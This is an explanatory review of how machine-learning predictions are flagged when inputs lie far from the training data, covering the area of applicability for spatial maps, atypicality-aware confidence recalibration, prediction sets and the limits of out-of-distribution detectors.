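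Meyer and Pebesma show this with 500 simulated sites in tight clusters around 50 locations. They measured error as root mean square error, a typical error size that gives extra weight to large misses. With randomly chosen folds, the estimated error was 0.019 and the true error inside the area was 0.022, but most of the map was outside that area. When they held back whole clusters, the area was much larger, the estimated error was 0.036 and the true error inside was 0.046. They call the estimated and true errors comparable in both cases, though in the second the true error was over a quarter larger.

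Researchers disagree about which cross-validation folds to use. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) compared the options on simulated maps of forest biomass in the Amazon basin, repeating each test 100 times. Random folds underestimated the error when the sites were clustered, and folds made of whole regions overestimated it when the sites were spread evenly. A third method, which chooses folds so that the distances in cross-validation resemble those on the map, worked well in both cases. When the model had to predict for a new region, even this method underestimated the error across the whole map. Estimated and true errors agreed better when the comparison included only cells inside the area of applicability.

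### Tests on maps with known answers

To test the area of applicability, Meyer and Pebesma needed maps on which they knew the right answer everywhere. They combined climate variables for Europe into 81 artificial quantities. For each quantity, they drew random samples of 25, 50, 75 and 100 sites, repeated each draw three times, and trained a random forest on each of the resulting 972 prediction tasks. Inside the area, the true error matched the cross-validated error on average, but outside it the true error was considerably larger.

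They examined one task with 50 sites in detail. The quantity ranged from 0 to 1, and the threshold was 0.64:

| Part of the map | Root mean square error |
|---|---|
| Estimate from cross-validation | 0.08 |
| Inside the area | 0.07 |
| Outside the area | 0.44 |
| Whole map | 0.10 |

These errors imply that only about 3% of the cells were outside, which is why the figure for the whole map still looks acceptable. The highest index values were in the Alps and on the west coast of Norway. Across the map, the index's correlation with the size of the true error was 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights.

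Makers of such maps more often show how much the forest's trees differ in their predictions for each cell. In this test, the pattern of these differences did not match the pattern of true errors. Beyond the range of the training data, each tree returns values it learned near the edge, so the trees' predictions can be similar however far away the cell is. Meyer and Pebesma still recommend showing both measures, because predictions inside the area can be poor for other reasons. They describe the area as a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee.

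The simulations also favoured the method. The artificial quantities followed directly from the climate variables, so most errors came from gaps in the training data. Real soils and plants also depend on things that the predictors do not record, so Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between the index and the error in real data.

### Turning the index into an expected error

For users who want a graded score, Meyer and Pebesma also convert the index into an expected error. They sort the cross-validated predictions by index and calculate the error in a sliding window of ten predictions. They then fit a curve to these errors that may rise with the index but never fall. The curve gives an expected error for each cell's index, so a user who can tolerate an error of 0.05, for example, can hide every cell with a higher expected error.

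The curve extends only as far as cross-validation provides examples. In the test with clusters, it stopped at an index of 0.50. Repeating cross-validation with ten different groupings, some of which made the model predict across larger gaps, extended it to 0.79.

How well this works varies a lot. In the test with clusters, the curve accounted for 82% of the variation in error from window to window. Over the 972 tasks, the expected errors accounted for an average of only 21% of the variation in true errors inside the area. Part of the difference is because errors in single cells are more erratic than averages over a window. But map users look up single cells, and the expected error for a single cell is a rough guide.

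### Masking cells or adding a layer

Meyer and Pebesma drew cells outside the area of applicability in pink, which hid the predictions there. Map makers can also put the same information in a separate layer that users lay over the full map. The free program CAST allows either approach. According to its manual, by Meyer and Schumacher, it outputs the dissimilarity index and the area separately, with the area coded 1 inside and 0 outside.

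Many published global maps had neither a mask nor such a layer. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, criticised well-known maps of soils, tree restoration potential and nematodes (tiny soil worms). The training data came mostly from merged databases, with sites concentrated in Europe and North America. The nematode map covered central Africa and north-east Asia without any training data from either. Errors could also pass from map to map, because the soil maps treated modelled climate values as true, and the nematode and tree maps did the same with values from the soil maps. Meyer and Pebesma wanted map makers to grey out areas whose predictor values are too different from the training data. They wrote that distributing global maps with no reliable indication of errors or of these limits was "not congruent with basic scientific integrity".

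Later work supports the worry about accuracy. *Assessing and improving the transferability of current global spatial prediction models*, by Ludwig, Moreno-Martinez and colleagues, re-examined published global maps. According to Linnenbrink and colleagues, the paper's estimate of how much variation the nematode model explains fell from 46% with random folds to 19% with spatially separate ones. For a map of leaf area relative to leaf mass, the estimate fell from 62% to 30%.

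Hengl, van den Hoogen and Routh, makers of the soil and nematode maps, responded in a 2022 interview, *Ways forward for Machine Learning to make useful global environmental datasets*. They argue that extrapolation is often useful, as in projections of future climate, and that policymakers cannot wait for perfect data. They propose publishing two layers with every map, one showing the uncertainty of each cell and the other the degree of extrapolation, and prefer this to masking because it gives users more information. However, they note that in one of their projects the error maps took about ten times as much computing as the predictions.

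Both sides want readers to know where a model extrapolates, but they disagree about whether to remove its predictions there. A mask protects people who never open a second file, but it also removes rough estimates that may be the only ones for a region and forces one threshold on every user. A separate layer avoids both problems but is easy to lose when someone feeds the map into another model, much as people who downloaded chemical predictions in bulk lost the domain marks.

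Map producers still differ in how they mark these areas. Lusk, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Crowdsourced biodiversity monitoring fills gaps in global plant trait mapping*, released maps of 31 plant traits, such as leaf area and seed mass. Each map comes with a separate area-of-applicability mask and a layer showing how much the predictions of the cross-validation models differ. *Navigating challenges in spatial machine learning*, a 2026 review, instead recommends masking the cells outside the area of applicability and reporting accuracy only for the rest. Many data sets still use neither approach. Fagan, Schwartz and DeFries, in *The responsible use of global remote-sensing datasets*, write that producers typically do not publish the location and density of their training data, which users need to calculate the index themselves.

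The index can also guide the collection of new data. Lusk and colleagues added observations by amateur naturalists to professional vegetation surveys, which increased the share of the map inside the area by an average of 2.43 percentage points. Average accuracy at the sites they held back for testing was marginally lower than with the surveys alone. A larger area means that the training data cover more kinds of environment, which does not necessarily improve the model's predictions.

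### One similar site or many

The index depends only on the nearest training site, so a cell near one isolated site gets the same index as a cell at the same distance from a dense group. If the isolated site was unusual or someone measured it wrongly, there are no other sites nearby to correct the prediction. Meyer and Pebesma listed this weakness in 2021, and *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure that addresses it. This measure, local data density, is the number of training sites whose distance from the cell is within the area's threshold. A cell with a density of 0 is outside the area, and a cell with a density of 1 is inside only because of one site.

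In the four-site example, the threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a distance of 3. Cell A has two sites within that distance, so its density is 2. A cell with 10 °C and 800 mm is 2.5 from each site. Its index is 0.63, three times that of cell A, but its density is 4. The two measures can therefore rank cells in opposite orders.

Schumacher and colleagues compared them on a simulated map of Europe with 100 training sites, placed at random in one test and in ten clusters in another. They fitted curves like those of Meyer and Pebesma and checked the expected errors against the true ones inside the area:

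| Measure | Variation in true error explained, random sites | Variation in true error explained, clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Dissimilarity index | 57% | 40% |
| Local data density | 74% | 71% |

Inside the area, errors were larger than cross-validation had suggested in low-density cells and much smaller in high-density cells. The cross-validation estimate was thus an average over poorly supported and well-supported cells. Density did better than the index in both tests, but these were only two samplings of one artificial quantity, and the density curve greatly overestimated the error in parts of the map with clusters.

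Schumacher and colleagues also mapped the number of plant species across South America using data from 703 real sites. In the western Amazon, the index was low, so the region looked well covered, but the density showed that few training sites were similar to it. Nobody knows the true values there, so the map cannot show whether the predictions are worse. CAST now calculates the density but does not yet use it to set the area's boundary.

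### What the distance leaves out

Both measures depend on which variables describe a cell. Newer maps often use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to summarise a year of satellite images of each spot. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) tested whether converting these lists into much longer ones, in which most entries are zero, helps. They trained simple models to predict tree height and elevation. For each, they held back regions or climates in 88 different ways and checked how well distance from the training data ranked the predictions by error. The longer lists improved the ranking for tree height in 77 of the 88 tests with one kind of embedding and 75 with another, but they did not help for elevation.

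The choice also changed which cells got a flag. When the researchers held back Europe in the tree-height test, 797 of 6,910 cells (about 12%) got a flag from only one of the two versions. Benson and colleagues conclude that before trusting the distance for a new quantity, map makers should check it against errors on held-back data.

They also point out that distance cannot detect a change in how the predictors relate to the quantity on the map. Suppose two regions have the same climate and soil, but people have grazed cattle in only one of them. A model trained in the ungrazed region will place the other well inside its area of applicability and may still get the vegetation wrong. Detecting that error requires measurements from the grazed region.

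## An atypicality score used to correct a classifier's confidence

Meyer and Pebesma turned a map cell's distance from the training sites into an expected error. Classifiers already report something similar, a confidence score, which their developers can adjust using an atypicality score. In *Beyond Confidence* (2023), Yuksekgonul and colleagues argued directly for this adjustment and proposed that developers release every pretrained model with a way to estimate atypicality as well as confidence. Work from 2025 and 2026 has largely confirmed the problem they described but has found limits to their remedy.

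### Measuring atypicality in a trained model

The atypicality of an input x depends on how common inputs like x are among the examples with each label y:

atypicality of x = −max over y of log P(x | y)

P(x | y) is the density of x among examples with label y. The formula uses the label under which x is least unusual, so a high score means x would be rare under every label. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the logarithm because densities of complex data are extremely small.

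An ordinary classifier does not calculate these densities, so the researchers estimate them from the network's last internal layer, which represents each input as a list of numbers. They fit a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the training examples of each label. Each label has its own centre, but all labels share one covariance, which describes how widely the data spread in each direction. Estimating a separate covariance for every label would need far more data. The score then depends on the distance from x to the nearest centre, relative to that spread. Using the average distance to the five nearest training examples instead gave broadly the same results.

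A label can also be atypical. Its score is the negative logarithm of its share of the training data, so a label with half of the examples scores 0.7 and a label with 1% of them scores 4.6.

Language models need no extra estimator, because they already assign a probability to any text. The atypicality of a prompt is the negative logarithm of that probability. This equals the sum of the scores of the individual words, so longer prompts tend to score higher. In a hypothetical example, an ordinary prompt of 50 words, each with a probability of 10%, scores 50 × 2.3 = 115, while a strange prompt of ten words, each with a probability of 0.1%, scores 10 × 6.9 = 69.

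### Four combinations of confidence and atypicality

Suppose that a network describes each photograph by two numbers. Dogs centre on (2, 0) and cats on (4, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and the two are equally common. Four photographs then get these scores:

| Photograph | Atypicality | Confidence | Name of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.3 | 98%, dog | Reliable |
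| (3, 0) | 2.3 | 50%, either | Ambiguous |
| (−3, 0) | 14.3 | over 99.99%, dog | Extrapolation |
| (3, 4.9) | 14.3 | 50%, either | Untrustworthy |

The names come from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who illustrate the groups with real pictures. An ordinary photograph of a golden retriever is in the reliable group. A picture that could be labelled either "hog" or "comic book" is ambiguous, and the model's low confidence is appropriate. A toy hog falls under extrapolation because the model is confident but was trained on nothing like it. An origami hog is also unfamiliar, but the model is uncertain about it.

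In the invented example, the photograph at (−3, 0) has the highest confidence because it is farthest from the boundary between dogs and cats. That confidence would be correct if the bell curves still described the data so far from their centres, but almost no training examples lie there to confirm that they do.

### Evidence that atypical inputs bring overconfidence

To test this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues sorted predictions into a grid by confidence and atypicality, then compared average confidence with accuracy in each cell. At the same level of confidence, the model was right less often on more atypical inputs, so it was more overconfident. This agrees with what Xiong and colleagues found on isolated images in the same year.

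They also divided test inputs into fifths by atypicality alone. Across six combinations of model and task, calibration error was between 0.3 and 2.9 percentage points in the most typical fifth and between 5.4 and 37.1 in the most atypical.

The paper supports the pattern with a theorem about a simple model. It assumes two labels, +1 and −1, and inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with the same spread in every direction. The true probability of +1 follows the logistic formula

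P(Y = 1 | x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β·x))

where β is a fixed list of weights. The model is correctly specified, which means that the developer fits this same formula and only has to estimate the weights. The weights must be small, so that x gives only weak evidence about the label. There must also be many training examples, and many more examples than weights. The atypicality of x is half its squared distance from zero.

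When a classifier gives a probability u above one half that the label is +1, its overconfidence is u minus the share of cases given that probability whose label is +1. Under the theorem, if inputs are split into equal groups by atypicality, average overconfidence is never negative and is larger in each group than in the next more typical one. The appendix prints the inequality backwards, but the proof matches the main text.

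The case for reporting a second number is that the classifier is more overconfident on atypical inputs than on typical ones at equal confidence. That claim depends on the experiments, because the theorem doesn't show it. In the theorem's formula, overconfidence depends only on u. The classifier is more overconfident on atypical inputs because they lie farther from zero and so tend to have higher values of u, where overconfidence is greater. A correction based on confidence alone could remove this error. The proof also relies on a property that holds only for stated probabilities up to about 73%, well below the levels at which overconfidence is most dangerous.

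Later research mostly treats the pattern as established. Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2025), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, call poor calibration in sparse regions well documented. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined rare labels in classifiers for 25 clinical conditions and found that calibration errors were concentrated among patients who had the condition, who were the smaller group. Withholding the least confident predictions helped less for conditions where this error was larger, and sometimes made the results worse.

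### How the correction works

Temperature scaling divides a model's scores by a constant, the temperature, and a value above 1 lowers confidence. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each atypicality group, the more atypical groups needed higher temperatures. Using a single temperature for all inputs nearly doubled the calibration error of one image classifier, ResNet-18, on the most typical fifth of inputs, from 1.7 to 3.1 points.

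Their method, atypicality-aware recalibration, makes the temperature depend on the input:

new score of label y = φ(a) × log P(y | x) + S(y)

Here a is the input's atypicality, P(y | x) is the model's original probability for label y, and S(y) is a fixed adjustment for that label. The multiplier φ(a) is one divided by the temperature, and the method calculates it from a quadratic formula:

φ(a) = c₀ + c₁a + c₂a²

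The developer first fits the Gaussian distributions to the training data. The developer then calculates the atypicality of each example in a calibration set, a separate collection of examples with known labels, and rescales these values to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Next, a computer finds the values of c₀, c₁, c₂ and the label adjustments that give the true labels in the calibration set the highest probabilities overall. A model with 1,000 labels has 1,003 values to fit, and fitting took under a minute on an ordinary processor in every experiment. For a new input, the system calculates its atypicality a, applies the formula to every label and converts the new scores into probabilities that add up to 100%.

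The researchers compare this to combining the opinions of experts with different levels of expertise. The model's own probabilities get less weight, relative to the fixed preferences among labels, when the input is atypical.

In an invented example, a model with two labels makes two predictions at 0.90. The temperature is 1.2 for the typical input and 2.5 for the atypical one, and the label adjustments are zero. A confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. Dividing the scores by the temperature raises the odds to the power of one over the temperature:

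| Input | Temperature | New odds | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1.2 | 9^(1/1.2) = 6.2 | 0.86 |
| Atypical | 2.5 | 9^(1/2.5) = 2.4 | 0.71 |

The effect of temperature also depends on the number of labels. If there were ten labels and the other nine shared the remaining 10% equally, a temperature of 2.5 would reduce a confidence of 0.90 to 0.39.

The correction can also change how predictions rank by confidence. A typical input with an original confidence of 0.85 would end at 0.81, above the atypical input that started at 0.90. A single temperature can never change the ranking when there are only two labels.

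The label adjustments can change the top label, but changing the temperature can't. If the second label had an adjustment of +1, the classifier's confidence in the first label would fall from 0.71 to 0.47 for the atypical input, and the second label would become the top one. For the typical input, the first label would remain on top, with a confidence of 0.70.

### Results on images and text

The table shows calibration error, in percentage points, for the six combinations of model and task. ImageNet contains photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and the two CIFAR collections contain small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 categories. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

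| Model and task | Most typical fifth, uncorrected | Most atypical fifth, uncorrected | Most atypical fifth, single temperature | Most atypical fifth, atypicality-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.1 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 2.9 | 8.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 0.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 14.2 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
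| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 37.1 | 10.5 | 10.9 |

A single temperature removed much of the error, and the atypicality-aware correction usually removed more, though not on CIFAR-100, where the uncorrected error was largest. The correction performed about as well as adaptive temperature scaling, a method from the same year that uses additional networks with millions of parameters to choose the temperature.

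Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested models whose training data had a few very common labels and many rare ones. For a model trained on an unbalanced version of ImageNet, the correction reduced calibration error on the rarest fifth of labels from 32 to 8 points and raised accuracy on them from 11% to 32%. Accuracy on the most common fifth fell from 72% to 63%, but the average over the five groups rose from 44% to 50%. However, the calibration and test sets contained all labels equally often. If the common labels were also common in use, the losses on them would count for more, and the same correction could reduce overall accuracy.

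None of the rival corrections in these tests adjusted the balance between labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain in accuracy came from using atypicality and how much came from that adjustment.

For language models, the researchers used Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. It sorted movie reviews into positive and negative, news articles by topic and questions by the type of answer they required. Its confidence came from the probabilities it gave to the first token (a word or part of a word) of each possible label. In all three tasks, accuracy fell from each quarter of the prompts to the next more atypical one. Calibration error was less regular:

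| Task | Calibration error by quarter, most typical first | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 2.3, 2.4, 5.1, 6.3 | 1.1, 1.4, 0.9, 2.1 |
| News articles | 18.0, 16.5, 16.9, 20.2 | 7.0, 2.7, 3.0, 2.8 |
| Questions | 13.9, 21.7, 23.8, 20.7 | 10.9, 6.8, 6.7, 15.0 |

The correction lowered calibration error and raised accuracy in all 12 groups. The paper's description of calibration error rising steadily with atypicality fits only the movie reviews. For questions, the most atypical quarter still had a calibration error of 15 points after correction.

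A later medical study, *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration* (2024), found even less of a pattern. It grouped GPT-3.5-turbo's answers by atypicality and found large, irregular calibration errors for typical and atypical cases alike. In most of the experiments, atypicality still helped predict which answers were wrong. Both models are now old, so neither result shows how current models behave.

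*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) adapts the idea to systems that locate objects in three dimensions. It sets the temperature for each detected object according to how densely the calibration data cover the region around the object's internal description. It also adds this density measure to two other standard recalibration methods.

### Skin lesions across skin tones

Skin lesion classifiers can perform worse on some skin tones than on others. A developer could correct a classifier's confidence separately for each skin tone, but this requires labeling every patient's skin tone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether atypicality could replace those labels.

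The researchers tested their correction on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 clinical images with nine diagnostic labels and skin tones graded from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). They compared it with a single temperature for everyone and with a separate temperature for each skin-tone group. Their correction did better in every group. Its accuracy was 69% in its worst group, compared with 63% in the best group under the other two methods. Its calibration error was 7.2 points in its worst group, close to the other methods' 6.2 points in their best group.

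The researchers suggest that the method without skin-tone labels did better than the one that used them because some groups had too few calibration images. There were 1,950 images for tones 1 and 2, but only 555 for tones 5 and 6, and 131 whose tone the annotators disagreed on. A correction based on atypicality learns from all the images together.

The gain in accuracy must come from the label adjustments, because neither of the other methods can change a diagnosis. About 66% of the images show inflammatory conditions, so a program that gave every patient that diagnosis would be right that often. An accuracy of 69% is not much better, and it doesn't measure how well the corrected model recognised the 573 images of malignant melanoma. The calibration results are more useful evidence that atypicality can partly replace skin-tone labels.

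### Prediction sets

A classifier can also report uncertainty by giving several labels instead of one. Conformal methods build a set of labels that contains the right one for a chosen share of inputs, here 95%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues started with two existing methods. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) add labels in descending order of probability while their total probability stays within a threshold determined from a calibration set. The regularised version (RAPS) adds a penalty that keeps sets small.

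Both methods met the 95% target on average but fell short for some atypical inputs and some low-confidence inputs. To correct this, the researchers divided the calibration set into 36 groups, using six levels of confidence and six of atypicality, and gave each group its own threshold.

Coverage became more even, but the effect on set size depended on the method. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average set shrank from 21.3 to 15.6 labels with APS but grew from 4.2 to 9.1 with RAPS. The RAPS sets had been short partly because they left out the right label on difficult images. In one difficult group for the larger ResNet-152, RAPS sets averaged 8.7 labels and contained the right one only 83% of the time. A separate threshold raised coverage in that group to 95%, but the average set grew to 33 labels.

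A person can check nine candidate labels, but a list of 33 shows little except that the classifier is unsure. For inputs that produce such long lists, a flag may be nearly as informative.

### Inputs unlike the calibration set

The correction depends on labelled examples that resemble the input. Yuksekgonul and colleagues drew their calibration and test data from the same collections, so the most atypical fifth of the test images had counterparts among the most atypical calibration images. A wholly new kind of input would have no such counterparts.

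The correction would still produce a number for such an input, and the quadratic formula can make that number worse than the original. Suppose the calibration set gave

φ(a) = 0.833 − 0.317a + 0.05a²

For an input of average atypicality, a = 0 and the temperature is 1.2. At a = 2 the temperature is 2.5, as in the earlier example. But φ rises beyond a = 3.2, and at a = 8 it reaches 1.5, which gives a temperature of 0.67. A prediction at 0.90 would rise to 0.96 because the input was extremely unusual. If c₂ were negative, φ would eventually fall below zero, and the least probable label would become the most probable. A developer can prevent both errors by holding the temperature constant beyond the range of the calibration set, but would have no calibration data to check whether that temperature is high enough.

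In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained image classifiers to recognise broad categories, such as dogs and fungi, using only some of the kinds within each category, then tested them on other kinds. The correct answer for a breed of dog the classifier had never seen was still "dog". One collection had 25 categories, with 383 kinds for training and 3,872 others for testing.

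On this collection, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91% on familiar kinds to 61% on new ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%, so calibration error rose from 2.5 to 21.7 points. Fitting a single temperature on new images of the familiar kinds reduced these errors to 1.4 and 17.8 points. The developer would therefore see a model that seemed almost perfectly calibrated, with no sign of the larger error on new kinds. A temperature fitted on the new kinds closed most of the gap, but using it would require knowing which images show new kinds.

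The networks' confidence fell more for poor-quality images than for new kinds of images. When Su and colleagues blurred or otherwise degraded familiar images until accuracy had fallen as much as it did for new kinds, confidence fell by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 for new kinds.

Here, an atypicality score failed to detect such inputs. Su and colleagues measured each image's distance from the nearest centre in the network's internal description, which is essentially the Gaussian score. On all four collections they tested, the chance that a new kind scored as more unusual than a familiar one was 45% to 47%, and guessing would give 50%. They explain that a network trained only on broad categories learns to ignore the differences within them, so a new breed ends up among the familiar dogs. They did not test atypicality-aware recalibration, but with this score it would have treated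 the new kinds as slightly more typical than the familiar ones.

A network that had first learned the 1,000 detailed ImageNet labels did better, with the chance rising to 75% and the difference in calibration error between new and familiar kinds shrinking from 19.2 to 12.8 points. Variety in the training data also helped. Overconfidence on new kinds was greatest in categories with few kinds in training, while confidence stayed well calibrated for dogs, which had 117. A developer can count these kinds before using the model, but the count does not reliably predict which individual category will fail.

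### Whether a separate flag still helps

If the corrected confidence were accurate for every combination of confidence and atypicality, readers who only had to decide whether an error rate was acceptable would not need a flag. At a corrected confidence of 0.71, the classifier would be right about roughly 710 of 1,000 ambiguous but familiar images and 710 of 1,000 unfamiliar ones. These readers could treat the two groups alike because the error rate would be about 29% in both.

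In practice, the corrected confidence is an average over inputs with the same original confidence and atypicality. Barbera and colleagues give an example in which a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to two groups of inputs of about equal size, in equally sparse regions. The true rate is 0.55 in one group and 0.65 in the other. A correction based on confidence and density cannot distinguish the groups, so it returns their average, 0.60, and leaves both errors in place. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that a model can be overconfident on some types of input and underconfident on others. Correcting within narrower groups would separate them but would require many more labelled examples.

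Barbera and colleagues instead train a small additional network to match each prediction to the labels of nearby examples. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average local calibration error by 36% and the largest by about 64%. The method still needs labelled examples nearby.

A flag on such an input cannot correct these errors, but it shows the reader that few examples support the corrected confidence. For this purpose, the flag should depend on how many calibration examples resemble the input rather than on how far the input lies from the training data. An input that is rare in the training data may be well represented in the calibration data, and its corrected confidence may then be quite reliable.

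A system can also use both scores without merging them. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes selective calibration, in which a second network receives the confidence score and several outlier scores, and learns to accept only inputs for which confidence should match accuracy. It can accept an input with a confidence of 0.60 if about 60% of similar predictions are right, and reject one with a confidence of 0.95 if the accuracy of similar predictions doesn't match. The reader gets fewer predictions, but their original confidence scores should be more accurate.

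A reader who sees a corrected score of 0.71 beside a warning about atypical data may lower it further, although the system has already reduced it from 0.90 for that reason. The display should therefore show whether the confidence score includes a correction for atypicality, and it could show the original score too. It should also indicate when the input lies outside the range of the calibration set, because a further reduction may then be justified.

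## Tests of whether detectors recognise unfamiliar images

A flag can warn of unfamiliar inputs only if the score behind it changes for them. In Su and colleagues' tests, the score barely changed for unseen breeds of dog. Researchers have tested many such scores on this task, called out-of-distribution detection, usually by training a classifier on some categories of photographs and then giving it photographs from others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual scores cannot do this reliably. Most detectors measure either how odd the classifier's internal description of an image is or how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither measurement shows whether the image came from a different source than the training data.

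### Two families of detectors

Feature-based detectors use the classifier's internal description of an image, a list of numbers called features. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance, essentially the distance to the nearest label's centre that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used in their atypicality score:

score of x = −min over c of (f(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here f(x) is the list of features for image x, μ_c is the average list for training images with label c, and Σ describes how widely the features spread around those averages. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, a difference of 3 from the average adds 9 to the distance for the first feature but only 1 for the second. The minus sign gives familiar images higher scores.

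Output-based detectors use the raw scores the classifier gives each label. The simplest detector flags every image with a low confidence score. Others use the largest raw score, the entropy (how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the labels) or the "energy", which combines all the raw scores into one number. Li and colleagues found that the confidence score was still competitive with newer methods.

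Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a more unusual score than a familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Su and colleagues used this measure for new kinds of images.

### A classifier that had never seen a dog

Li and colleagues trained a small network to classify images of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the known images with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing. A feature that distinguishes cats from vehicles, such as fur, will usually fit dogs too, so the network's features for cats and dogs almost entirely overlapped. Output-based detectors can fail in the same way. Another small network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified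 dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks.

Networks with two or three labels need few features, which makes them easy cases for a critic. So the researchers also tested four networks trained on the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The unfamiliar images were close-ups of textures, photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist website, and ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of ordinary photographs from other categories.

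To find out how much of the error came from the features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector doesn't have. On the difficult sets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two. They call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible error, because no feature-based detector can separate images with identical features. The shortfall is only an estimate of that error, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

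Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. When the researchers reduced the features to between 32 and 256 combinations, using the unfamiliar images to choose them, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by over 10 percentage points on average. In an invented example, every feature has a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones by 3 in a single feature. Using that feature alone, the average squared distance is 1 for familiar images and 10 for unfamiliar ones, and the AUROC is 0.97. Adding 499 irrelevant features raises the averages to 500 and 509, but individual images vary by about 32 either way, so the AUROC falls to 0.58.

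The best features depend on the kind of unfamiliar images the detector encounters, so a developer can't simply keep one set. The feature combinations that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist images worse.

Some familiar photographs show objects from several categories, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate. Output-based detectors separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They also gave pictures of striped textures confidence scores as high as those of familiar images. Across 14 networks and all three unfamiliar sets, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

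BART, a language model trained on varied texts to judge whether one sentence follows from another, did even worse. At the same threshold, it accepted as familiar over 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions. But the task was the same and only the kind of text was new, so flagging these pairs would often have been unnecessary.

### Larger models, ensembles and generative models

Larger networks trained on more data recognise unfamiliar images better. At the 95% threshold, the confidence score of a small network, ResNet-18, accepted 83% of ImageNet-OOD images, compared with 56% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest model that Li and colleagues tested. But the largest model still had an irreducible error of over 5% on these images, and the best of six detectors did worse than the oracle. Some of the gains from scale arose because models had already seen the "unfamiliar" categories in training.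 Among 54 models, detection improved sharply for those first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come.

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task, and disagreement among them can be a sign that an image is unfamiliar. The networks disagree where the training data do not determine the right label. With more training data they agree more, even about images unlike any they were trained on. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that used many possible settings of its last layer. As the training data grew, the classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar images. The test supports their argument, but it varied only one layer of one network, and the networks in a full ensemble may differ more from one another.

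Adding the two families' scores together improved detection of textures for some networks but gave no consistent advantage elsewhere. In one test, adding unfamiliar images to the training data improved detection of most new categories but cut accuracy on altered images of known categories by over 10%, because the network had learned to give low confidence to anything unusual. The researchers also trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers labelled "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which resemble the known classes more.

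Generative models seem better suited to the task because they estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution. Yet a low probability does not mean that the image came from elsewhere. This depends on a ratio:

probability of x from another source ÷ probability of x from the training source

A generative model estimates how probable an input is among familiar data, but not among unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that has learned the familiar curve perfectly flags values far from 0 in either direction, including −2, which is almost certainly familiar, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of all the data, gives lower probabilities the further right an input lies, and its AUROC is 0.92, the best possible in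 this example.

Fine detail can mislead a generative model too. If half of the training images show cats of 10 breeds and half show dogs of 1,000 breeds, each cat breed is 100 times as common as each dog breed. A model that learns these frequencies will rate every dog as far more unusual than any cat, which does not help detect other animals. In tests with real images, the Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, did reasonably well on iNaturalist photographs but failed badly on textures.

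### When detection can be learned

These experiments do not show whether a better method could succeed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this question mathematically in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. In their framework, a detector learns only from familiar examples. Detection is learnable if, with enough examples, the detector's error comes as close as desired to the lowest possible error for every permitted combination of familiar and unfamiliar data.

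Researchers have proved that recognising unfamiliar inputs is impossible in general when they can overlap with familiar ones, and that it can remain impossible when they don't. They also found that it is possible under some conditions, for instance when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

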